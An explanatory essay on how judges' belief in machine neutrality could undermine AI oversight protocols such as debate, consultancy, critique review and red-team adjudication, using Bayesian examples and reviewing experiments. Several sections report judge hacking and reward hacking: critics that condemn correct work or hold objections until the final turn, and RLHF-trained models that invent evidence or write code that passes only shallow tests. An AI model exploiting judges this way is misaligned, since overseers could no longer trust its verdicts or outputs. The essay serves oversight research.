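# Human judges' belief in machine objectivity and the oversight of AI

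## Human judges, AI arguments and the belief that machines are neutral

In several methods for supervising advanced AI systems, a human judge makes the final decision about which AI output, argument or verdict to accept, though a weaker AI model can also fill this role. The judge usually knows less about the question than the AI, so a good decision depends on how closely the judge examines what the AI presents. Many people think machines are more neutral than people. Judges who share this belief may check AI arguments too little and so reach wrong verdicts.

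In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. An AI with access to the full text argued for one of two answers and supported it with quotations. Software compared each quotation with the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. A verified mark shows that the words occur in the story, but not whether the next sentence retracts them or the character who speaks them is lying. To find out, a judge has to question the AI or wait for an opponent's reply, and either takes time. The effort will look less worthwhile if she thinks of the AI as a neutral reporter than if she thinks of it as an advocate. Belief in the AI's neutrality may therefore lead to under-scrutiny, which means checking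 an AI claim less than its real chance of error warrants.

Her verdict matters beyond the one story because developers use verdicts like it to train models. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how human judges say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers use those preferences to improve the model. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the judges cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that merely sound truthful.

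Human verdicts also inform decisions about whether to release a model. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a future in which AI agents do much of the research into whether the next model is safe, and people judge whether the evidence is strong enough to deploy it. The paper argues that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. At the extreme, a model wins approval by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking. The argument is based on how training works, and the paper does not test it on reviewers. If the argument holds, a blind spot that many judges share is worse than occasional careless mistakes, because training can teach a model to exploit it.

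### Four settings in which people judge AI

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which a judge evaluates the work of a model that may know more than the judge.

In debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems, with each debater rewarded for winning. In the paper's example, the debaters argue about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to consider the point on which the debaters end up disagreeing, rather than everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. In the story experiments of Khan and colleagues, debates ran for three rounds and human judges chose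 the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers.

In consultancy, one AI consultant argues for a single answer with no opponent, and the judge questions the consultant before deciding whether to accept the answer. Experimenters typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed their version as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where one person faces one expert who may or may not be honest. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges reached 78% accuracy with consultancy. When AI models were the judges, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive but rose as debaters became more persuasive.

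In critique-assisted review, a person evaluates an AI output with the help of an AI critic that points out possible flaws. Irving and colleagues described the idea and its difficulty in 2018. An answer may have a flaw too subtle for a person to see, so developers train a system to point flaws out, but the criticism may itself be mistaken, and then someone has to point that out too. The reviewer therefore has to question both the original output and the criticism. UK AISI asks whether people rely on such assistance too little or too much, given how accurate it is.

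A red team tries to make a model do something harmful or forbidden, and red-team adjudication is the process of deciding afterwards whether the attack succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues list the judgement calls involved in automated red teaming: which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret the record of what the model did, and how to present the results. When an AI makes those calls and a person signs them off, the person is judging a verdict that may come with almost no supporting argument.

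### Neutral, competent, trusted, agreed with

The machine heuristic is the standard name for the idea that people credit machines with neutrality. The term comes from *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), a chapter on how the technology that carries a message affects the message's credibility. Sundar uses "heuristic" to mean a stored rule of judgement that a cue triggers. Here the cue is that a machine appears to be the source. The rule, first formulated for online news, is that if a machine chose a story, "it must be objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". In wider use, the term covers the belief that machines are accurate as well as objective and unbiased. The part about neutrality is the objectivity belief.

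Sundar introduced the rule to explain an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical news stories with labels that credited different sources. They rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had. Sundar offered the heuristic as a probable explanation, and only later experiments measured it directly. It was not the only apparent influence even in the original experiment, because participants liked the stories best when the label credited other users. Sundar also expected a human-like interface to weaken the effect. This is a reason for caution in applying the heuristic to present-day AI, which produces arguments in fluent conversational prose and seems much less like a machine than a 2008 news page did.

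People easily move from thinking a machine is neutral to thinking it is competent. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, one respondent valued the neutrality of AI in the legal system, citing its "incorruptibility". Another pointed to competence, writing that AI could be fair because it "takes much more into account than a judge could". A third accepted that AI takes a neutral position but noted that it can only use the information people give it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises Li's finding that people see algorithmic decisions as less driven by bad intentions or self-interest than human ones. This finding also concerns neutrality, because it is about the motives behind decisions rather than their quality.

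In consultancy, a judge can be right to think the consultant competent but badly wrong to think it neutral, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer may know the story perfectly. The two beliefs also need different remedies. Telling judges how often a model errs corrects an inflated view of its competence, but a judge could know the exact error rate and still assume that the errors aren't biased in any particular direction.

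Automation bias is behaviour in which a person follows automated advice despite evidence to the contrary, or misses a problem because the automated system failed to flag it. The judge in the story experiment shows it if she sides with the AI after seeing a passage that contradicts it. Her behaviour alone does not reveal whether she thinks the AI is neutral, thinks it is cleverer than she is, or is simply tired. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point to another possible reason in *Confirmation bias*. People whose job is to evaluate a model may assume that it must be very capable, because otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it.

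Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes and discount the rest, can occur without a machine. A judge who leaned towards an answer before hearing from the AI, and then accepts a weak argument for it, would probably have accepted the same argument from a person. The two biases can also combine. Once a judge knows which answer the AI prefers and expects the AI to be right, that expectation becomes the prior belief that she goes on to confirm. To separate the two biases, an experiment has to vary the stated source of an argument while keeping the argument the same.

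People also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, when they reject advice from an algorithm that they would accept from a person. They often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human adviser's, and they resist algorithms more in moral and emotional matters than in technical ones. Other experiments find that people prefer the algorithm's advice. So learning that an argument came from an AI won't necessarily make a judge less critical of it. Some judges will become more suspicious, and on a panel with both kinds of judge, the effects could cancel out in the average even though most members misjudge the argument.

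### From a belief to a wrong verdict

For the objectivity belief to damage oversight, four things have to be true together:

1. Judges hold the belief about the AI whose work they are judging.
2. Because of it, they check that work less than they otherwise would.
3. With less checking, they accept errors that they would have found.
4. Nothing else in the protocol, such as an opposing debater or a second judge, corrects the verdict.

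No known study both measures judges' belief that machines are neutral and tracks how it affects their verdicts in an oversight protocol. Existing studies each cover one or two of the steps between the belief and the verdict.

Believing that machines are objective does not automatically lead a judge to check their arguments less. Sundar notes that a heuristic can produce a snap judgement, but that people can also use one deliberately to aid a careful analysis. A judge might think that machines have no agenda of their own and still read every line.

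The step from less checking to more errors has better support, though from a setting with human debaters. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop a debate, and scored them by

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Every extra round costs 0.05 points. By her own estimate, a judge who is 90% sure could gain about 0.47 points on average from learning the truth, so going on is worth a good deal to her. At 99.5% the most she can expect to gain is about 0.045, less than the price of one round, and she does best to stop. Anything that inflates a judge's confidence will therefore cut the examination short, even for a judge who is trying hard to score well. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after a single round or straight after changing sides, which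 left the debaters no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. What made those judges confident is unknown, and with human debaters it cannot have been a belief about machines.

A good average score can hide errors that get through this way. Recchia and colleagues used two-answer questions on which the model under review was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was right mostly but not always. On 100 such questions, a judge who accepts everything the model says scores 75 and catches none of its 25 errors. A second judge who catches 15 of the errors but wrongly rejects 15 correct answers also scores 75. The average does not distinguish the two, although the first judge provides no oversight. Blind acceptance looks better the more reliable the model is. In a consultancy where the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time, the first judge would score 50, no better than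 guessing, and the problem would be obvious.

The remedy is to report accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows what an overall score can conceal, using language models as the overseers. Across 4,551 judgements on compliance tasks, elaborate records of how the work was done made some overseers confidently reject correct work. Their ability to tell good work from bad had not changed, but their threshold for rejecting work had, which accuracy alone does not show. These overseers became too suspicious, which is the opposite of under-scrutiny, and human judges may behave differently, but overall accuracy has the same limitation when humans are the overseers.

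A judge's low error rate on ordinary questions would not show that the protocol corrects for her mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* starts by assuming that people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from a given distribution. But debaters trained to win will not draw their questions from everyday life, and may steer towards strange ones that people mostly answer wrongly. A judge with a 1% error rate on familiar questions could then be wrong about most of what she is asked in a debate.

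### How the question arose

Doubts about the judge are as old as the debate proposal. Irving and colleagues rested it on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Replace the judge with an efficient algorithm H that says yes or no. If H has to answer a question q unaided, it can handle only the problems in the class P, those that are easy to solve. If a model supplies an answer x for H to check, the reach extends to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. One round of objection gives

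∃x ∀y H(q, x, y):

there is an answer x that H accepts whatever objection y the opponent raises. Let the number of turns grow with the size of the question and debate reaches PSPACE, every problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, which is thought to be far larger. The whole construction leans on H returning the right value at the final step. It has no term for a judge whose answer changes with who, or what, supplied x.

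"AI Safety via Debate" acknowledges that people are not like H, its idealized judge. It discusses belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic, and asks whether any reply could change the mind of a judge who already believes something false. The paper expresses the hope that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and that majority votes, better instructions or training could bring people above it. Its formal experiment could not test this, because the judge was an image classifier. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

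A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) focused on the human judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They described debate as an amplifier that removes a strong judge's biases but enlarges a weak judge's, because debaters facing a weak judge do best by exploiting those biases. They argued that only experiments could show whether people are strong enough judges, and that machine learning researchers lacked the training to run them. In one of the few informal experiments they had tried, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the mistake.

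"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed in 2019 that people play the debaters, because AI could not yet debate in ordinary language. That was a sensible way to study reasoning, but it removed the machine, which is what the belief in objectivity is about. Michael and colleagues followed much the same plan, and their best-known figures, 84% accuracy for debate and 74% for consultancy, come from judges who faced human debaters. When GPT-4 argued instead, they found no difference between the two protocols. They suspected that the model was not yet skilled enough at deception or argument. The experiment was not designed to isolate what judges thought of a machine.

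UK AISI now lists "systematic human error" as a separate research problem. The causes it names include idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Judges' beliefs about machines have no separate entry, though a question about slavish reliance on AI assistants comes close. AISI frames the problem as designing rules under which fallible judges still produce good training signals, for instance by weighting verdicts by confidence, pooling several judges or letting them talk before they decide. Griffin (2026) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that a first round of grants funded cognitive science among other fields. Experiments on the biases of debate judges have also begun to appear. They include *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used human judges with differing prior beliefs,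 and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026).

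## When the belief would change a verdict

A judge can believe that machines are neutral without that belief changing any of her verdicts. A small calculation shows when it would change one, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. All the numbers are assumed for illustration.

### One AI arguing, then two

Suppose a judge must decide whether a claim is true. Her own evidence gives it odds of 2:3, a probability of 40%, so left alone she would reject it. An AI consultant then argues that the claim is true. If r is the chance, in her opinion, that the AI is arguing for the right side, Bayes' rule gives

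new odds = (2/3) × r/(1 − r).

Suppose a judge thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true, and an AI then supports it. If she believes the AI is 60% reliable, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 and ends at 50%, undecided. If she believes it is 90% reliable, she multiplies them by 9, ends at about 86% and accepts the claim. The AI tips her towards acceptance when the reliability she assigns it exceeds the probability she had given to the claim being false, here 60%. Had she been 95% sure the claim was false, she would have needed to believe the AI was more than 95% reliable. Her belief about the AI therefore matters most when she knows little about the claim, which is the situation people design oversight protocols for.

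The single number r mixes competence with neutrality. Let k be the chance that the AI knows the right answer and h the chance that it argues for what it thinks is true. On a question with two possible answers,

r = kh + (1 − k)(1 − h),

where the last term covers an AI that is mistaken, argues against its own view, and so ends up on the right side by accident. Two judges might both put k at 90%. The one who thinks the AI is neutral sets h at 100% and gets r = 90%. The one who suspects it of advocacy sets h at 62.5% and gets r = 60%. They agree completely about how much the AI knows, and the objectivity belief accounts for the whole gap between 86% and 50%.

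The usual consultancy experiment assigns the AI to the right side half the time and the wrong side half the time. This fixes h at 50%, which makes r 50% however much the AI knows. The side it argues for then carries no information, and only the content of its arguments should move the judge from 40%. Trust is sometimes justified, though. If an AI does pick the right side 90% of the time, 86% is the correct conclusion and the suspicious judge is wrong.

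People seem to find h hard to estimate. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed AI assistants to make false claims. Even participants who had learned to adjust how much they relied on the assistants were unsure whether the falsehoods came from malicious instructions or honest mistakes.

In a debate, a second AI argues that the claim is false. If the judge trusts both debaters at 90%, the second divides her odds by the same 9:

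(2/3) × 9 × (1/9) = 2/3.

She is back at 40%. The same happens at any level of trust, provided it is equal.

Experiments fit this pattern loosely. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the same model argued both sides of questions about science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, but judges grew more confident. Khan and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes by cause and listed "too trusting" as a cause in consultancy but not in debate. This supports the pattern less than it seems to, because they defined the category as going along with an incorrect consultant, and debates have no consultant. Neither study measured whether judges thought the AI was neutral.

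The consultancy case applies more widely in practice because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

### Statements that nobody checks

Equal trust cancels only on the question of which side to believe. Each debater also makes many smaller statements along the way, and the judge has to decide which of them to check. Suppose she checks a statement only if

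q × L > c,

where q is the chance she gives that it is wrong, L is the loss from accepting it if it is wrong, and c is the cost of checking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes a framework of this kind, borrowed from behavioural economics, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. With a loss of 10 and a cost of 1, a judge who sees a 25% chance of error expects to lose 2.5 by not checking, so she checks. At a 5% chance she expects to lose 0.5, and doesn't.

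Suppose the debater arguing for the claim now fabricates a quotation, in a debate where no software verifies quotations. If a genuine quotation would triple the odds, a judge who believes this one is genuine moves from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%, and accepts the claim. If she had looked it up, she would have stayed at 40% or gone lower. Her trust led her to the wrong answer even though she trusted both debaters equally.

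An alert opponent can prevent this. Once the opponent objects that the quotation is invented, the judge can no longer think that each debater has only a 5% chance of being wrong about it, because one of them must be. If she trusts them equally, each has a 50% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 5, and she checks. In debates, therefore, trust should do harm mainly through statements the opponent never contests, perhaps because it missed them or because the judge stopped before it could reply, as some judges did in Michael and colleagues' experiments.

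*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time AI saves, extends the checking rule so that workers choose how long to check as well as whether to check. The lower they believe the error rate is, the less they check, and below a certain rate they should stop altogether. In one worked example, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but the net result is a loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra defects are counted. A worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes. Under the model's assumptions, too much trust is therefore more harmful than too much suspicion. The paper also notes that a worker with an accurate view of the error rate would check little if the stakes were low, so a judge who skips a check does not necessarily trust the AI too much.

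*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, found that people who trusted the system more agreed with it more often (a correlation of 0.43), while those who trusted it less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The experiment measured trust in general, not belief in the system's neutrality, and a correlation cannot show whether trust changed people's behavior or the reverse.

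Other results suggest that the rule is too simple. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants*, participants who received no feedback rated the unhelpful assistants as more deceptive, but how much they relied on an assistant was unrelated to its quality. A judge may suspect an AI and fail to act on the suspicion. If so, changing judges' beliefs would affect their verdicts less than the arithmetic implies.

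A judge may also be slow to correct such a mistaken belief. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) assumes in its simulation that people learn how reliable an AI is only when they verify its work, and that they form a vaguer, more favorable impression when they use it without checking. The judge who starts at 25% keeps checking and finds out how often the AI errs, while the judge who starts at 5% never checks and so has little reason to revise her estimate.

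### Unequal labels and shared mistakes

If the judge trusts one AI more than the other, the effects of her trust no longer cancel out. Suppose a protocol calls one AI the "answerer" and the other the "critic", and the judge trusts the answerer at 60% and the critic at 90%, perhaps because a critic sounds like an impartial inspector. Her trust in the answerer multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by 1.5, and her trust in the critic divides them by 9, so the net effect is to divide the odds by 6. If her own evidence made the answer 60% likely to be correct, she now thinks it is 20% likely. If the answer was in fact correct, the labels have led her to the wrong verdict.

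No known experiment isolates the effect of such labels on human judges, but unequal roles can cause trouble with AI judges. In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both a proposer, who solves a mathematics problem, and a critic. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge, a weaker model, increasingly rejected correct ones. In the longer version of the game, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and denounced it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word. Those causes don't involve a belief in neutrality, but a human judge who held that belief would presumably be easier for such a critic to convince.

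A different problem arises when both debaters rely on the same false premise. Neither will attack it, and the judge may count their agreement as two independent confirmations. If the judge initially gives the premise a 40% chance of being true and trusts each debater to be right 90% of the time, counting both multiplies the odds by 81 and raises the probability to 98%. But if the debaters are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the second confirmation adds no evidence, and the judge should be only 86% confident, even if 90% is a fair estimate of the model's reliability. When debaters agree, the judge's trust in them compounds instead of cancelling out as it does when they disagree, so a debate can leave the judge more confident in a shared error than a consultancy would.

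Copies of one model are common in practice, as in the debates of Carro and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' work to be more correlated than human researchers' work because the agents share weights and training data. They give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model is safe but depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. A reviewer who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

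Different models may not be independent either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best panel of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Models acting as debaters could behave differently.

### Errors that training finds

Training on a judge's verdicts makes an AI's errors depend on the judge, because it favours whatever the judge approves. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the judge catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones get through. If the model learns to make mistakes in those proportions, subtle errors rise from half of its mistakes to 90%, and to about 99% after another round. A judge who missed half of all errors at random would not change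 the proportions. Judge hacking therefore depends on a stable pattern in what the judge misses, and it can happen without the model intending to deceive.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge just as it might find one in the software. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside in their version of the selection argument. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a future model. More human feedback does not solve the problem there, because people already approve of some wrong answers. In science, later experiments usually expose mistakes, but a mistaken verdict that a model is safe could lead developers to release it before anyone finds the error.

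The best evidence with human judges comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models on rewards designed to imitate human approval, then had people judge work the models produced before and after training. On questions about long passages, with three minutes per question, approval rose by 6 to 9 percentage points while correctness barely changed. Under one of the two reward schemes, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0%. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence, much like the debater with the fabricated quotation.

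The programming half of the experiment shows the mechanism most clearly. A pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. It learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed every test the evaluators devised. The result shows that training can exploit a predictable human weakness, in this case a habit of light checking. The researchers did not study what evaluators believed about machines, so it remains open whether training can exploit a belief in machine objectivity in the same way.

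The effect appears quickly with AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model argued alone, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers conclude that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions.

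According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. Juries with varied members might reduce the risk, but a majority vote will not help if most members share the bias. The paper also argues that a protocol has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just average ones. By that standard, a belief in machine neutrality held by most jurors would be a serious weakness, since any tone or format that made a model seem impartial would win votes from most of the jury. No known study has tested whether models learn to use such a tone or format to win votes.

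### A prediction for each protocol

If judges in consultancy come to believe more strongly that the AI is neutral, but their view of its competence stays the same, they should accept more wrong answers. The effect should be largest among judges with little evidence of their own. If it is just as large among judges who were nearly certain of the answer at the start, the Bayesian account is wrong.

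In debate, the same change should not favour either side on points the debaters dispute. It should lead judges to accept more planted falsehoods when the opponent does not challenge them, and this effect should shrink when the opponent objects.

In critique-assisted review, researchers could show every reviewer the same correct answers with the same mistaken criticisms, and vary only whether the critic is labeled an impartial checker or an opponent of the answer. Reviewers who see the impartial label would probably reject correct answers more often.

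Red-team adjudication offers the most direct test of the checking rule, because software can log whether a reviewer opens the record of an attack before approving the AI's verdict. If the rule holds, reviewers who think the AI is neutral will open fewer records and miss more wrong verdicts than other reviewers. Making the record quicker to read should narrow that gap. In the example above, the judge who puts the chance of error at 5% starts checking once the effort of checking falls below 0.5.

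## The Penn State experiments on trust in machines

All of these predictions concern judges who think the AI is neutral. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University have spent years studying whether people believe machines are neutral and whether that belief changes their behavior. S. Shyam Sundar, who introduced the machine heuristic in 2008, works there, and many of the other experimenters are his colleagues or former students. Their field is media and communication, so their participants book flights, read headlines and look at photographs rather than judge debates or sign off safety tests. The experiments mainly address whether people hold the belief, though one or two touch on whether it makes them check less.

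### Measuring the belief

Some researchers have measured the belief with a handful of loosely related statements. In *Are you aware of what you are watching?* (2022), a study of online video recommendations, participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that machines are more objective than humans when performing a task, that they make better ethical decisions, and that a machine's decision does not cause damage to others. These are rather different ideas, and people's answers reflected that. To check whether a set of statements measures one thing, researchers use Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form is

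α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between the answers to any two of them. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. The three statements reached 0.56, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.3, while four statements about the credibility of the recommendation system reached 0.89. A total score on the three statements reveals little about whether someone thinks machines are neutral, because she may agree about objectivity and disagree about ethics.

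Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, built a more careful scale from three surveys with 1,129 people in all. They first asked 270 people open-ended questions, and wrote candidate statements based on the answers and a formal definition of the concept. Another 448 people then rated the statements, and the researchers used exploratory factor analysis to find groups of statements that people answered alike. The third survey, of 411 people, tested whether the same grouping held in a new sample. The final scale has seven statements. Yang and Sundar also identified six sets of labels that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

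Agreement with the seven statements is an effect of the heuristic, so a person in whom it is strong should tend to agree with all of them. The labels describe separate beliefs that contribute to the heuristic, and a person can hold one without the others, for example by thinking machines efficient but not fair.

Of the six labels, only "fair" clearly concerns neutrality. "Efficient" and "expert" concern competence. "Rigid" could be a complaint or a compliment, since a machine that can't bend its rules also can't bend them to favor someone. "Superfluous" and "complex" have no obvious bearing on neutrality. A judge could therefore score high on the heuristic mostly because she thinks machines are quick and skilled. The score combines the AI's knowledge (k) and its honesty (h), which the earlier calculation kept separate.

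A shorter measure has the same problem. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, asked 477 people whether a job done by a machine is done objectively, without error, without bias and accurately. Two of the statements concern neutrality and two concern competence. Alpha was about 0.8, so people who credited machines with one quality tended to credit them with the others, which makes it hard to tell which perceived quality is responsible for any effect.

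The average score was 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 1.30. These participants, recruited online before chatbots were in wide use, were mildly sceptical on average. Their views varied a good deal, with some holding the belief and others rejecting it.

### Card details for a machine

The best-known evidence that the heuristic predicts behavior comes from *Machine Heuristic* (Sundar and Kim, 2019). Sundar and Kim asked 160 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing website, to find and buy a plane ticket through a chat agent, which was either a human or a machine. The agent returned the flight information, then asked for the participant's credit card details. Participants were more willing to give these details to the machine than to the human. Those who believed more strongly that machines are secure and trustworthy were more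 willing than weaker believers to give the machine their details, but the two groups did not differ when the agent was human.

The comparison with a human agent makes the finding more convincing. If the strong believers had just been more trusting people, they should have been more willing to disclose to both agents. They were more willing only with the machine, so the effect had something to do with machines. The cause might still have been something other than the belief, such as familiarity with computers, because the experimenters could randomly assign participants to an agent but not to a belief.

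The word "disclose" also needs some care, because participants reported whether they intended to provide the card details, according to Penn State's announcement of the study, *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*. What people say about their privacy often differs from what they do. The task also gave participants nothing to check, so the risk they took in giving a machine their card number is different from overlooking a flaw in an argument.

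The belief in this experiment was also broader than the objectivity belief, because it included a judgement that machines are competent to keep data secure. The announcement suggests that people may also trust machines because they think machines don't gossip or have unlawful designs on private information, which is closer to a belief in neutrality. Sundar pointed out that this reasoning overlooks the motives of the people who build and run a machine, which may have none of its own. A judge in a consultancy can make the same mistake if she reasons that an AI has nothing to gain from deceiving her.

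### The skewed faces

Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, came closer to testing scrutiny. They built 12 versions of a prototype AI system that recognised emotions from facial expressions, and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw sample photographs from the system's training data. In the most extreme version, every happy face was white and every unhappy face was Black. A system trained on such pictures can learn to treat race as a sign of emotion and then misread a smiling Black person as unhappy.

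Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* gives the fullest account of the conditions. The first experiment distributed the races unevenly between the two emotions. The second left a race out, for example by showing only white people in both the happy and the sad categories. The third combined these with their opposites and a balanced set, which made five conditions:

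- happy faces Black, sad faces white
- happy faces white, sad faces Black
- all faces white
- all faces Black
- no link between race and emotion

White participants made up most of the sample in the first two experiments. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. In each experiment, the researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

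Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias. They started to notice it when the system performed badly, for instance by classifying white people's emotions correctly and Black people's wrongly. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to identify the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

Sundar has offered two explanations. One is the machine heuristic, by which people trust AI to be neutral and so see no problem. Sundar also credited the heuristic in a local newspaper interview, reported by Rogers in *PSU study*, but added that participants thought the system was doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones, and so did not think about race. This second explanation sounds more like inattention, since someone looking at expressions might miss the same pattern in flashcards that a human teacher had put together.

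Participants may also have seen the pattern without realising that it mattered. It takes some knowledge of machine learning to predict that a system will learn to respond to race when its developers wanted it to respond to smiles. The question about equal treatment would not distinguish these participants from those who never noticed the pattern, or from those who noticed it and trusted the machine not to be biased by it, because all three groups would answer that the system was fair.

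The differences between participants somewhat favor attention over faith in machines as the explanation. Black participants noticed the skew when the pictures linked their own group with unhappiness, which is when they had most reason to notice. If they had noticed more simply because they had less faith in machines, they should also have objected to the reverse arrangement, with happy Black faces and sad white ones, which is just as skewed. But they may have expected AI to be biased against them in particular, in which case their beliefs about machines did play a part.

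Participants' response to poor performance also fits poorly with the belief explanation. People firmly convinced that machines are neutral should have explained away the misclassified faces, but participants generally took them as evidence of bias. Sundar told Rogers that many people dismiss such errors as one-off failures, so some may still believe machines are neutral. An earlier experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), found that cues about racial diversity in the training data, or among the people who labelled it, raised expectations of fairness and increased trust. People evidently can take training data into account when the interface includes information about it, but those cues were reassuring, and accepting reassurance is easier than spotting a fault unprompted.

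Inattention, or not knowing what to look for, explains these results at least as well as the belief that machines are objective. All 12 prototypes were AI systems, so there is no human learner for comparison. A simple follow-up would show people the same photographs, telling half that a machine would learn from the photographs and half that a human trainee would. If both groups missed the pattern equally often, the belief about machines could not be the cause.

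The result matters for oversight even if inattention explains it, because the evidence of the flaw was in plain view. In red-team adjudication, a log might include whether a reviewer opened the record of an attack, and by that measure most of these participants would have counted as careful.

Interviews show in more detail how the belief can accompany light checking. For *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) watched 30 adults aged 18 to 39 research science-related dilemmas in the summer of 2023, using Google and Microsoft's Bing-Chat, a chatbot that cited its sources. Many assumed that the chatbot was inherently correct. Participants often checked whether it had summarised its sources accurately, but not whether the sources agreed, or they relied on recognising a source's name. All of them conversed with the chatbot, but they did not use the conversation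 to test its credibility. Such questioning is a judge's main tool in a consultancy. The assumption the researchers describe concerns correctness more than neutrality, and 30 interviews cannot show that it caused the light checking.

### Good and bad opinions of the same machine

People also have unflattering stereotypes of machines. Researchers now call the favourable belief described so far the positive machine heuristic and distinguish it from a negative one. In *AI Agency in Fact-Checking*, Lan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the negative one as the belief that AI is mechanistic or simplistic and does badly at tasks that call for nuance or empathy.

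In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 US adults news headlines in simulated social media posts, with a fact-checker's verdict attached. The fact-checker was either an AI or a human, and it either cited evidence that contradicted the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no explanation. Each participant saw one of the six combinations, so the groups averaged about 49 people.

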